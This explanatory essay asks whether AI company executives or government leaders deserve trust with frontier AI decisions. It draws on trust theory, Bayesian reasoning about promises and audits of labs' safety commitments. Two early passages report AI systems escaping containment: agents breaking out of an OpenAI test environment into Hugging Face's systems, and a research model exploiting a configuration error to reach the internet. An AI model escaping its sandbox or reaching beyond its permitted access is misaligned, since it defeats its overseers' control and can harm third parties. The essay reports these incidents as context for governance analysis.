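# Judging whether AI company executives or government leaders can be trusted with decisions about powerful AI

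## The decisions at stake and what it means to trust a leader with them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives and boards, along with a small number of elected and appointed officials, decide whether to train a new model, who may use it, and what happens when it does something nobody wanted. Most of the people affected have no part in these decisions and cannot see the evidence behind them. They have to depend on the judgement of those who decide, so it matters whose judgement deserves trust and for which decisions.

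Events in 2026 gave the question some urgency. Over the summer AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of the largest labs said that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe both episodes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, ruled out a pause on the ground that China would not join it. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and outside audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

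### Six decisions and who holds them

No American lab needs anyone's permission to start a training run. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence to develop or release a model. A commentary in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without a statute authorising it. That leaves the rules a lab sets for itself. One example is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a group of OpenAI managers recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic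 (2026) describes its own policy as a "voluntary framework". In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company, the right to request outside review of its risk reports. That right does not include stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a use.

Using a model inside the company before release is a separate decision, and the one the public sees least. A lab can use an unreleased model for its own coding and research, and the company alone decides when that is safe. The June order hardly affects this, because it invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and that period never begins for a model used only inside the company. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for greater visibility into internal deployments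 and for compulsory incident reports.

On paper, release is also the company's decision. OpenAI (2025) states that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. But on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody, as TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government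 approval*, citing The Information. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, in a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts may be right in a narrow sense, since a company that agrees to a request has not received a permit. The government finished a testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October the list of models it covers was still unknown, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

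When something goes wrong at an AI company, the company largely decides who hears about it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires labs to report a narrow class of critical incidents confidentially to a state office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit that law and the European rules. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for telling the public about incidents and that he wanted one. A federal duty to report was still only a proposal on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the incoming Congress's plans.

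The same survey lists government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models among outside groups' demands, so the decision to pause also remains with the companies. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of those models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, but the June order to Anthropic shows that officials with no general power to pause AI can use a narrower law to take a particular model off the market within hours.

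Military and surveillance use depends on a contract and on what each side can do when they disagree about its terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September. Anthropic has challenged that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). For now, a lab can refuse a use, but the Pentagon can shut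 it out of military work for refusing. Allowing "all lawful purposes" leaves the limits to the law and, day to day, to the officials who interpret it.

Other governments divide these decisions differently. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it does not cover military use. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the labs. China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering most chatbots to the public, but the rule does not cover models used only inside the company.

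### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone else's decision. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities and circumstances that justify that dependence. People often trust those who don't deserve it, such as swindlers, and distrust competent, honest officials whom they dislike. Opinion polls measure trust, so a rise in the polls does not make a leader safer to rely on.

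Credibility is narrower than trust. It concerns how far to believe what a leader says, given the evidence. Bessent's statement that the United States cannot pause is quite credible as a forecast of what the administration will do, but his candour does little to show whether Americans should rely on his judgement about when a pause is necessary.

It also helps to specify which decisions the trust covers, because a general verdict that executives or politicians "can be trusted" is too broad to be useful. Someone might reasonably leave the technical testing of a model to a lab but want the same lab to have no say in the decision on surveillance.

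### Three accounts and one release

Most research on trust inside organisations starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". According to *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* (2016), one of the model's main contributions was to separate this willingness from the other party's trustworthiness. The model divides trustworthiness into three parts. Ability means having the skills the matter requires. Benevolence means wanting good for the person who trusts, apart from any profit to oneself. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

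Some field evidence supports the scheme. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management, and that their views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. Because the study measured employees' perceptions, it helps explain why people come to trust their bosses but does not show whether the bosses deserved that trust. The employees also had some experience of how their managers treated them, and most citizens have less direct experience of Altman or Bessent.

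Mayer and colleagues explain trust mainly by the trusted person's character, while Russell Hardin, an American political scientist, explained it by that person's interests. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he argued that I trust you when I think you have a reason of your own to take my interests seriously in the matter at hand, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, because your interests include mine. The account fits a shopkeeper who depends on regular customers well, but it fits a distant official badly. Hardin doubted that most citizens know enough about their governments to trust them in this sense at all, and that doubt applies equally to the head of an AI company.

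The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and has often argued since, that people should aim to place trust well, giving it only to those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter in question. She thinks that more trust, a common demand in public discussion, is a poor aim because trusting untrustworthy people does harm. To place trust well, people need evidence they can understand and test. Publishing more material does not necessarily help, since an organisation can release a great many documents and still mislead the public.

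The launch of GPT-5.6 shows how far these accounts can diverge. Suppose we ask who should decide which customers get the model first, OpenAI or the officials who asked it to hold the model back.

A person who judges by ability, benevolence and integrity could well pick OpenAI over the government. Its staff built the model and know it best. The company presented its plans to the government before the launch, told the public about the restriction and said that it did not want the arrangement to last, which suggests integrity. It also argued on behalf of the developers, businesses and security professionals who would go without the model. The government's civilian centre for testing AI models has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The National Security Agency, which the June order puts in charge of deciding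 which models are dangerous enough to cover, may be far more capable, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by.

Hardin's account supports the opposite conclusion, at least at first. If attackers misuse the model, much of the damage falls on hospitals, banks and others who may never have bought anything from OpenAI. The company earns money from wide access and bears only part of that loss. An official earns nothing from the sales and would take some of the blame for an attack. But when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a requirement that its directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such a rule changes what directors may consider, but the company still needs revenue. The official also has an interest in the decision, because choosing a company's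 customers gives them the power to hand out favours.

On O'Neill's account, neither OpenAI nor the officials have yet earned the trust to make this decision. OpenAI did not name the partners who got early access, and the officials published no criteria for choosing them. Nobody outside could check whether the restriction matched the danger. A sensible outsider would withhold trust until one side or the other supplied information that could be checked.

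Each of these verdicts is open to dispute. Someone who doubts OpenAI's motives, for example, will think it pleaded for its customers to protect its sales. But some of the accounts are more useful than others for judging distant leaders. Benevolence is the hardest quality to observe in a stranger and the easiest to fake. Interests can be checked against pay, contracts and election calendars, and O'Neill's demand for testable evidence applies to everyone. Ability and integrity are still good criteria when judged by conduct rather than reputation.

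### Promises that cost nothing

Much of what leaders offer as evidence consists of promises. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make and nothing to go back on, and the reason such statements carry little information is a matter of arithmetic. Call a leader sincere if they intend to keep the promise. On hearing it, an observer should revise the odds that the leader is sincere as follows:

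odds afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere leaders who would make the promise ÷ share of insincere leaders who would make it)

When a promise requires no sacrifice, nearly every leader makes it, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. In an invented example, an observer thinks a lab's chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about pausing if safety tests go badly. If 95 percent of sincere executives and 90 percent of insincere ones would promise to pause, hearing the promise raises the observer's estimate that the executive is sincere from 50 percent to about 51. If the promise came with a condition that only 20 percent of insincere executives would accept, but 95 percent of sincere ones still would, the estimate would rise to about 83 percent. Refusing to make a promise that requires no sacrifice is stronger evidence than making it. With the first set of numbers,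 a refusal would lower the estimate to 33 percent.

The Accord contains both firm commitments and statements of intent. On 3 December, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Anyone with access to the facts can establish whether a company hired an auditor on time, but a company whose committee misses its deadline can still say that it aimed to meet it. A company could break even the firm commitment with little consequence if nobody checks, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

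Claims about powers can also be easy to make. OpenAI's board committee has the authority to delay a release, but Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a lab admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process.

A promise that a leader could break without penalty can still be informative if the leader and the listener want the same outcome, because the leader then has no reason to mislead. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this formally in 1982. A promise can also become harder to break after a leader has made it. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like the Accord's can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. California's law goes further and penalises a lab for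 materially false statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. It therefore helps to ask what a leader would lose by breaking a promise, and who would notice, before counting it as evidence.

It is best to judge a particular leader in a fixed order. The first step is to settle the criteria, which should be the same for executives and politicians, because anyone who looks at the record beforehand will be tempted to choose the criterion their own side passes. The second is to compare promises with conduct, for companies and then for governments. Testimony from insiders, rivals and the public comes next, because it is easier to weigh once the record is known. After that, the judgement should consider what each leader stands to gain, what they have given up and whether anybody can stop them, and allow for what they keep secret. The last step is to compare the two groups and ask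 which of the six decisions, or which part of one, to leave with whom.

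## Setting criteria that apply equally to executives and politicians

### Framing the comparison

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that Hardin put trust in the form "A trusts B to do X". Comparisons between executives and officials often go wrong because X differs between them. An observer might judge a lab's chief executive on product safety and a president on foreign policy, and learn nothing about which of them to rely on. X should be one decision, described narrowly enough that either of them could make it, such as whether to put a new model on general sale after tests show that it could help attackers break into hospital networks.

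The comparison should also cover a set period, because a leader's reasons to behave well change over time. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) model an agent who makes sacrifices to keep up a reputation, and find that the agent is tempted to stop when the stakes that make the reputation valuable fall low enough. A politician who cannot stand again, or an executive who is about to leave, may be in that position. President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time. Judgements about him and about the head of a lab should both cover only the period up to that date.

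Powers usually outlast the people who hold them. If Congress let the president halt the deployment of a model, the next president would inherit that authority, just as a new chief executive inherits control over the company's safety decisions. People judging either kind of leader can therefore ask whether they would accept a successor they dislike holding the same power.

If a leader is not trusted with a decision, somebody else makes it, as officials partly did with the launch of GPT-5.6. In the hospital example, the alternative to the lab's decision might be an official's decision, a delay, or a rival's release of a similar model a few months later. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, criticizes earlier models of trust because the game they describe ends as soon as one person declines to trust another. In practice, that person can still monitor the other, take out insurance,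 sue or impose sanctions.

### Six criteria

Six criteria cover most of what an outsider needs to know. The questions are the same for both groups, although the evidence comes from different places:

| Criterion | Question | Evidence about an executive | Evidence about a government leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Do the leader and their advisers understand this decision? | Safety tests that outsiders can repeat; past forecasts about the company's models | Technical staff and budget; past forecasts about threats and policies |
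| Honesty | Do the leader's statements match what they knew at the time? | Internal documents, sworn testimony, regulatory filings | Inspectors' reports, court filings, declassified records |
| Record of keeping promises | Did the leader keep promises that had become inconvenient? | Dated commitments on testing, release and pauses | Dated commitments in orders, agreements and campaigns |
| Interests | What does the leader gain or lose from each outcome? | Shares, pay, revenue, position against rivals | Elections, donors, personal holdings, control over budgets |
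| Exposure to checks | Who can stop the leader in time, and have they ever done so? | Board, regulators, courts, key staff | Courts, legislature, inspectors general, voters |
| Openness | Does the leader give outsiders the means to find errors? | Test results, incident reports, funding sources | Criteria for decisions, legal opinions, contracts |

The first three are O'Neill's tests for placing trust well. The last draws on principles she proposed for journalism, which the Leveson Inquiry into the British press endorsed, according to the University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*. She wanted the media to be open about their errors, the payments they make and receive, and the financial interests of their owners and editors. The same demands could apply to a lab or a ministry with little change.

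Competence and interests need to be judged separately. Raub (2017), in *Rational Models*, distinguishes doubts about whether someone can honour trust from doubts about whether they have an incentive to abuse it. Better advisers can help a leader who doesn't understand cyberattacks, but they do little about one who understands the danger and profits from ignoring it.

The list leaves out goodwill, which some philosophers consider essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues this point against Hardin with the example of a sexist employer who treats his women employees well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. His visible interests all look fine, which makes a similar problem hard to detect in a distant leader. That is a good reason to pair the question about interests with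 the one about openness.

### How the two offices differ

In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) includes experts, officials, governments and business among those whose trustworthiness is in doubt, and says people find all of them hard to judge because power and knowledge are so unequal. But the inequality takes different forms in a company and in a state.

Executives usually know more about the technology than politicians do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says that until recently governments learnt about a new model only when the company announced it publicly or chose to tell them earlier. This knowledge helps a lab decide well, but it also makes it easier to mislead whoever supervises the lab.

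A lab can refuse a customer or take a ministry to court, but unlike a government, it cannot arrest anyone or command troops. Only a government can make every lab in its territory slow down at once, which the labs say they cannot do alone. The same coercive power lets officials punish a company for criticism or use its models against the public.

The ways to remove a bad leader also differ. A board can dismiss a chief executive at a single meeting, unless the executive controls enough votes to replace the board. Voters have to wait for an election, and convicting an impeached president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But citizens can vote for president, while almost none of the people affected by a lab's decisions can vote for its board.

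All of this is relevant to how much harm a bad leader could do. An executive does damage mainly through one company's models, though that damage could still be enormous. A head of government can act through several companies, the armed forces and the police.

### When the chance is high enough

How sure should someone be before they depend on a leader? The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), treated the question as a bet. Let p be the chance that the leader honours the trust. Let G be the gain if they do and L the loss if they don't, both measured against the realistic alternative. Trusting pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

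p × G > (1 − p) × L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G gives Coleman's condition:

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The condition is equivalent to p > L/(L + G). If the loss is nine times the gain, p must exceed 0.9.

Raub describes an experiment in which a player called Eve has 20 points, which she can keep or pass to Adam. If she passes them on, the experimenter triples them, and Adam either returns 30 or keeps all 60. Eve stands to gain 10 points or lose 20, so she should pass them on only if she thinks the chance that Adam will share is above two-thirds.

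Higher stakes require far more confidence. Coleman's early 1980s essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros late on a Friday and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. If the bank expected to earn £5,000 (an invented figure), it was risking 40 times what it stood to gain and needed to be more than 97.5 percent sure he would repay. Hambros could be that sure because its business was knowing shipowners, but few citizens know a president or a chief executive nearly as well.

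*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) reaches a similar result from the seller's side. In its model, the more buyers could lose from a bad purchase, the more trust a seller must maintain to keep persuading them. The trust required approaches certainty as the possible loss grows without limit.

Coleman's condition also implies that the more trustworthy leader is not always the better choice. In an invented case, an observer puts p at 0.85 for an executive and 0.9 for an official. For the executive, the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, so p must exceed 0.83, and the executive passes. The official's wider powers raise the gain to 20 and the loss to 200, so p must exceed 0.91, and the official narrowly fails. If the official could also stop a dangerous race between labs, the gain might be 30. The threshold would then drop to 0.87, and the official would be a much better choice than the executive. Most of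 the argument over governments and companies is about the size of the gain and the loss, though people often frame it as an argument about character.

Doubts about a leader also compound. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a leader is competent and 90 percent sure that the leader is acting in good faith can be only 81 percent sure of both, if the two are independent.

Coleman's condition is a standard for judging trust, but it describes people's behavior poorly. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer use economic games to argue that rational self-interest explains only part of why people trust one another. The condition also considers only average outcomes, so a cautious person facing a ruinous loss could reasonably demand a higher p than it requires.

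### How evidence should move the estimate

Coleman observed that p is often the least known of the three quantities, so people look for information that will move their estimate of it well above or below the threshold. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, as it does for a promise a leader has only just made. The likelihood ratio now compares the share of trustworthy leaders who would have kept the promise with the share of untrustworthy leaders who would have kept it.

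Suppose, to keep things simple, that a trustworthy leader would honour the trust in the decision at hand and an untrustworthy one would not. Then p is just the chance that the leader is trustworthy. The observer starts at 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The cheap promise is to publish a safety report every year. The costly one, for an executive, is to delay a profitable release after bad test results, and for an official to publish a damaging report before an election. All the figures are invented:

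| What the observer sees | Trustworthy leaders who would do this | Untrustworthy leaders who would do this | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap promise kept | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Costly promise kept | 80% | 16% | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cheap promise broken | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Costly promise broken | 20% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Even after the leader keeps the promise that is hard to keep, the observer's probability that the leader is trustworthy is just under 0.9. Keeping the easy promise barely raises that probability, but breaking it lowers the probability a lot, because a leader gains so little by breaking it that few trustworthy leaders would.

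Confidence would pass 0.9 only after seventeen easily kept promises in a row, and only if each were independent evidence, which is seldom the case. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that people become credible through reliable behaviour and sometimes benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built. Someone who plans to do that will keep all seventeen promises, so a record of keeping small promises is weak evidence about a decision with far more at stake.

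When a leader keeps or breaks a promise, observers should also ask what they had expected the leader to do. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that tells a succession of customers what it will do. The customers can see whether it kept its word in the past. An honest firm always does what it announced, and an opportunistic firm does as it likes. When customers doubt an announcement, they learn something about which kind of firm it is by seeing whether the firm keeps its word. In some circumstances, honest firms avoid ambitious promises because customers think opportunists are more likely to make them, so a leader who promises little is not necessarily hiding something.

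### Errors of framing

A common mistake is to compare a real company that has a record of leaks, rushed launches and broken promises to an ideal government that is expert, impartial and quick. People make the opposite mistake just as often when they compare an efficient company to the worst agency they have dealt with. The economist Harold Demsetz called this way of arguing the nirvana approach in 1969. Belfield's proposal shows how hard it is to avoid. He argues that a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies could be safer and more legitimate than one led by big technology companies or a single state. He may be right, but the companies have a record, while the joint project exists only as a design. A fair comparison would include the delays, leaks and quarrels that international projects usually have. Belfield acknowledges that such institutions may take years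 or decades to build.

Charisma also misleads people when they judge a leader by one another's opinions. Coleman recalled that in the early 1950s, the reputations of graduate students in Columbia University's sociology department would rise fast, then collapse when somebody saw the student's actual work. The professors had little contact with the students, so they relied on their colleagues' views and took each new favourable opinion as independent confirmation. An executive's reputation among investors, or a politician's within a party, can grow in the same way. Coleman thought that people with different interests were a more independent source, and that the leader's own performance was the best evidence.

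Reputations can also fall for reasons that have little to do with conduct. Coleman examined surveys in which Americans answered the same question about their confidence in the people running major companies, Congress, the executive branch and six other institutions. Confidence fell for seven of the nine between 1966 and the mid-1970s. He suspected that more aggressive news coverage explained part of the decline, alongside real failures such as the Vietnam War.

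People can treat agreement with a leader's politics as evidence that the leader is trustworthy, an error that is hard to notice in oneself. Pew Research Center's surveys have found for decades that Americans trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, although the government's competence does not change that much on inauguration day. Similarly, someone who wants a pause in AI development is inclined to believe any executive who calls for one. A useful test is to imagine a leader from the other side doing the same thing. Someone who would have called the June order against Anthropic an abuse, or praised it, under a different president should judge it the same way under this one.

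Shared aims give a leader less reason to mislead, but that consideration belongs under the interests criterion, where it counts once and only for the decision at hand.

### When nobody can estimate p

Some people will object that p is meaningless for a decision that nobody has taken before and nobody can undo. A bank can draw on thousands of past loans, but no leader has a record of decisions about whether to release a system that people may be unable to recall or control. The public also can't build up trust gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that when two parties may have a large conflict of interest, the stakes between them rise over time, which lets each learn about the other while little is at stake. An irreversible decision removes that chance unless the leader can divide it into stages, such as releasing the system to a few hundred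 customers before everyone else.

The objection is right that nobody can estimate a president's trustworthiness to two decimal places, and probably not even to one. But Coleman's condition only requires the observer to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose informed people's estimates for some leader range from 0.5 to 0.95. If the threshold is 0.3, all of them should let the leader decide. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 0.99 and none of them should. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold lies between their estimates.

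In the 0.99 case the sensible response is to look for an outside check. If a check prevents a share c of the loss, the condition becomes:

p/(1 − p) > (1 − c) × L/G

If p is 0.75 and the loss is nine times the gain (both figures are invented), the leader fails the test without a check but passes with one that prevents more than two-thirds of the loss. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the check has to prevent about 97 percent of it. Few auditors or committees could promise that, which is a strong argument for not making such a decision until someone can.

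Checks can also raise p. In James's model, an agent who knows that the employer may catch them and withhold their pay is more likely to do the work than one whom the employer trusts without checking. Some philosophers would say that the employer is then relying on the agent and no longer trusting them, but the distinction hardly matters to hospital patients. However, O'Neill warns that excessive rules on transparency and accountability can undermine trust. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which simulates repeated dealings between players, finds that those who trust unconditionally are open to exploitation, and that an intermediate amount of checking usually works best when checking takes a lot of time or effort.

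The reply to the objection has a weakness, since L and G are guesses too. Someone who sets no upper limit on the loss will conclude that nobody should ever decide, although leaving the decision to a rival lab or a hostile state may carry the same unlimited loss. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if patients die waiting for a treatment that a model would have helped to find. The realistic alternative should include these possibilities from the start.

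The timing of a check on a leader matters as much as its strength. The threat of a fine, a lawsuit or a lost election may deter a leader and so raise p, but none of these prevents any of the loss once the leader has made an irreversible decision.

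## Checking what AI companies promised against what they did

AI companies have made so many promises about safety that both critics and admirers can always find a broken or kept one to support their view. Checking each promise in a whole set by the same method, before judging the people who made them, avoids this problem.

### How to audit a promise

The method has five steps:

1. Copy the promise word for word, with its date, and save the page.
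2. Turn it into questions that two strangers would answer the same way. "We take security seriously" yields no such question. "Did the company hire an outside auditor by 31 December?" is one.
3. Decide what would count as proof, then look for it. A test that outsiders can repeat is worth more than a press release announcing that the company has complied.
4. Score each answer as kept, broken, unproven or not yet due.
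5. Go back to the page later, especially around the launch of a new model, and record any change in the wording.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a promise covers anything. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* On one reading of the July wording, the commitments would never have applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders.

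### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive audit of these commitments, which Apple also signed in July 2024, bringing the number of companies to 16. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangers before release, including with outside experts (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
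- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, staying as close as they could to the original wording. For example, the promise to empower "trust and safety teams" became a question about whether the company names such a team and documents that it has adequate resources or the authority to act. With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. For each one, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. Two of them scored every item separately and had to give a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the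 disagreement to vague wording, which suggests that the White House and the companies drafted the promises loosely.

OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest with 13. The published abstract gives the average as 52 percent, but the paper's results section gives it as 53.3.

The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. But the paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks for this commitment, which would raise the average to 23 percent and leave 10 companies at zero. The result is poor either way, and readers can spot the discrepancy only because the researchers published every score.

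The totals somewhat overstate how well the companies kept their promises. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also serves to advertise the models. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. Without the four questions on that commitment, the average score falls from 53 to 47 percent.

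Points that few companies earned are more informative. Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had real authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Besides the point for safety teams, OpenAI missed the points for reporting its models' limitations and for having a programme to detect insider threats. Someone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's leaders would learn more from those gaps than from the 83 percent.

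None of this shows that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. An auditor would need to know what a company was doing before it signed to tell whether its promise had an effect.

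### What a search of public documents misses

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public proof. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, so some may have kept promises without telling anyone. This is most likely for security promises, since describing defences in detail can help an attacker. If, hypothetically, half of the companies with an insider-threat programme would mention it publicly, finding no mention would only halve the odds that a given company has one. That is a reason to score such a promise as unproven and ask the company for evidence. Wang and colleagues add that each question on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

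A company can also score well under this method because its documents describe its conduct too favorably. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. But according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe, and the Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests through in a week. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on safety. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports on principle, so these allegations could not affect OpenAI's score.

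Counting only published proof treats every company alike, whereas an audit that also counts leaks will be hardest on whichever company journalists follow most closely. But published proof leaves out much of what someone deciding whom to trust would want to know. A sensible compromise is to score the published proof first, then list contrary evidence beside it, along with the company's reply.

Contradictory behaviour is also hard to score. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

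Careful assessors can reach opposite conclusions about the same programme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who was assessing the labs at the time, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded flaws in its models, although the commitment covered them. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI both available points for rewarding such reports. The scheme may have changed in between, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a scheme with large exclusions arguably complied.

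### Scoring the promises themselves

Checking whether companies kept their promises is not much use if the promises ask for very little. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an evaluation of AI companies' safety frameworks that assessed what the companies had promised, not whether they had kept their promises. It covers twelve companies that published a framework after promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Six other companies that made the same promise, including France's Mistral AI, had not published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

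The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much danger it will accept and how it measures that danger. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who can object. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total score, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each heading by their own judgement of importance. A framework scores from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that it doesn't mention the subject. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

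| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
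| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

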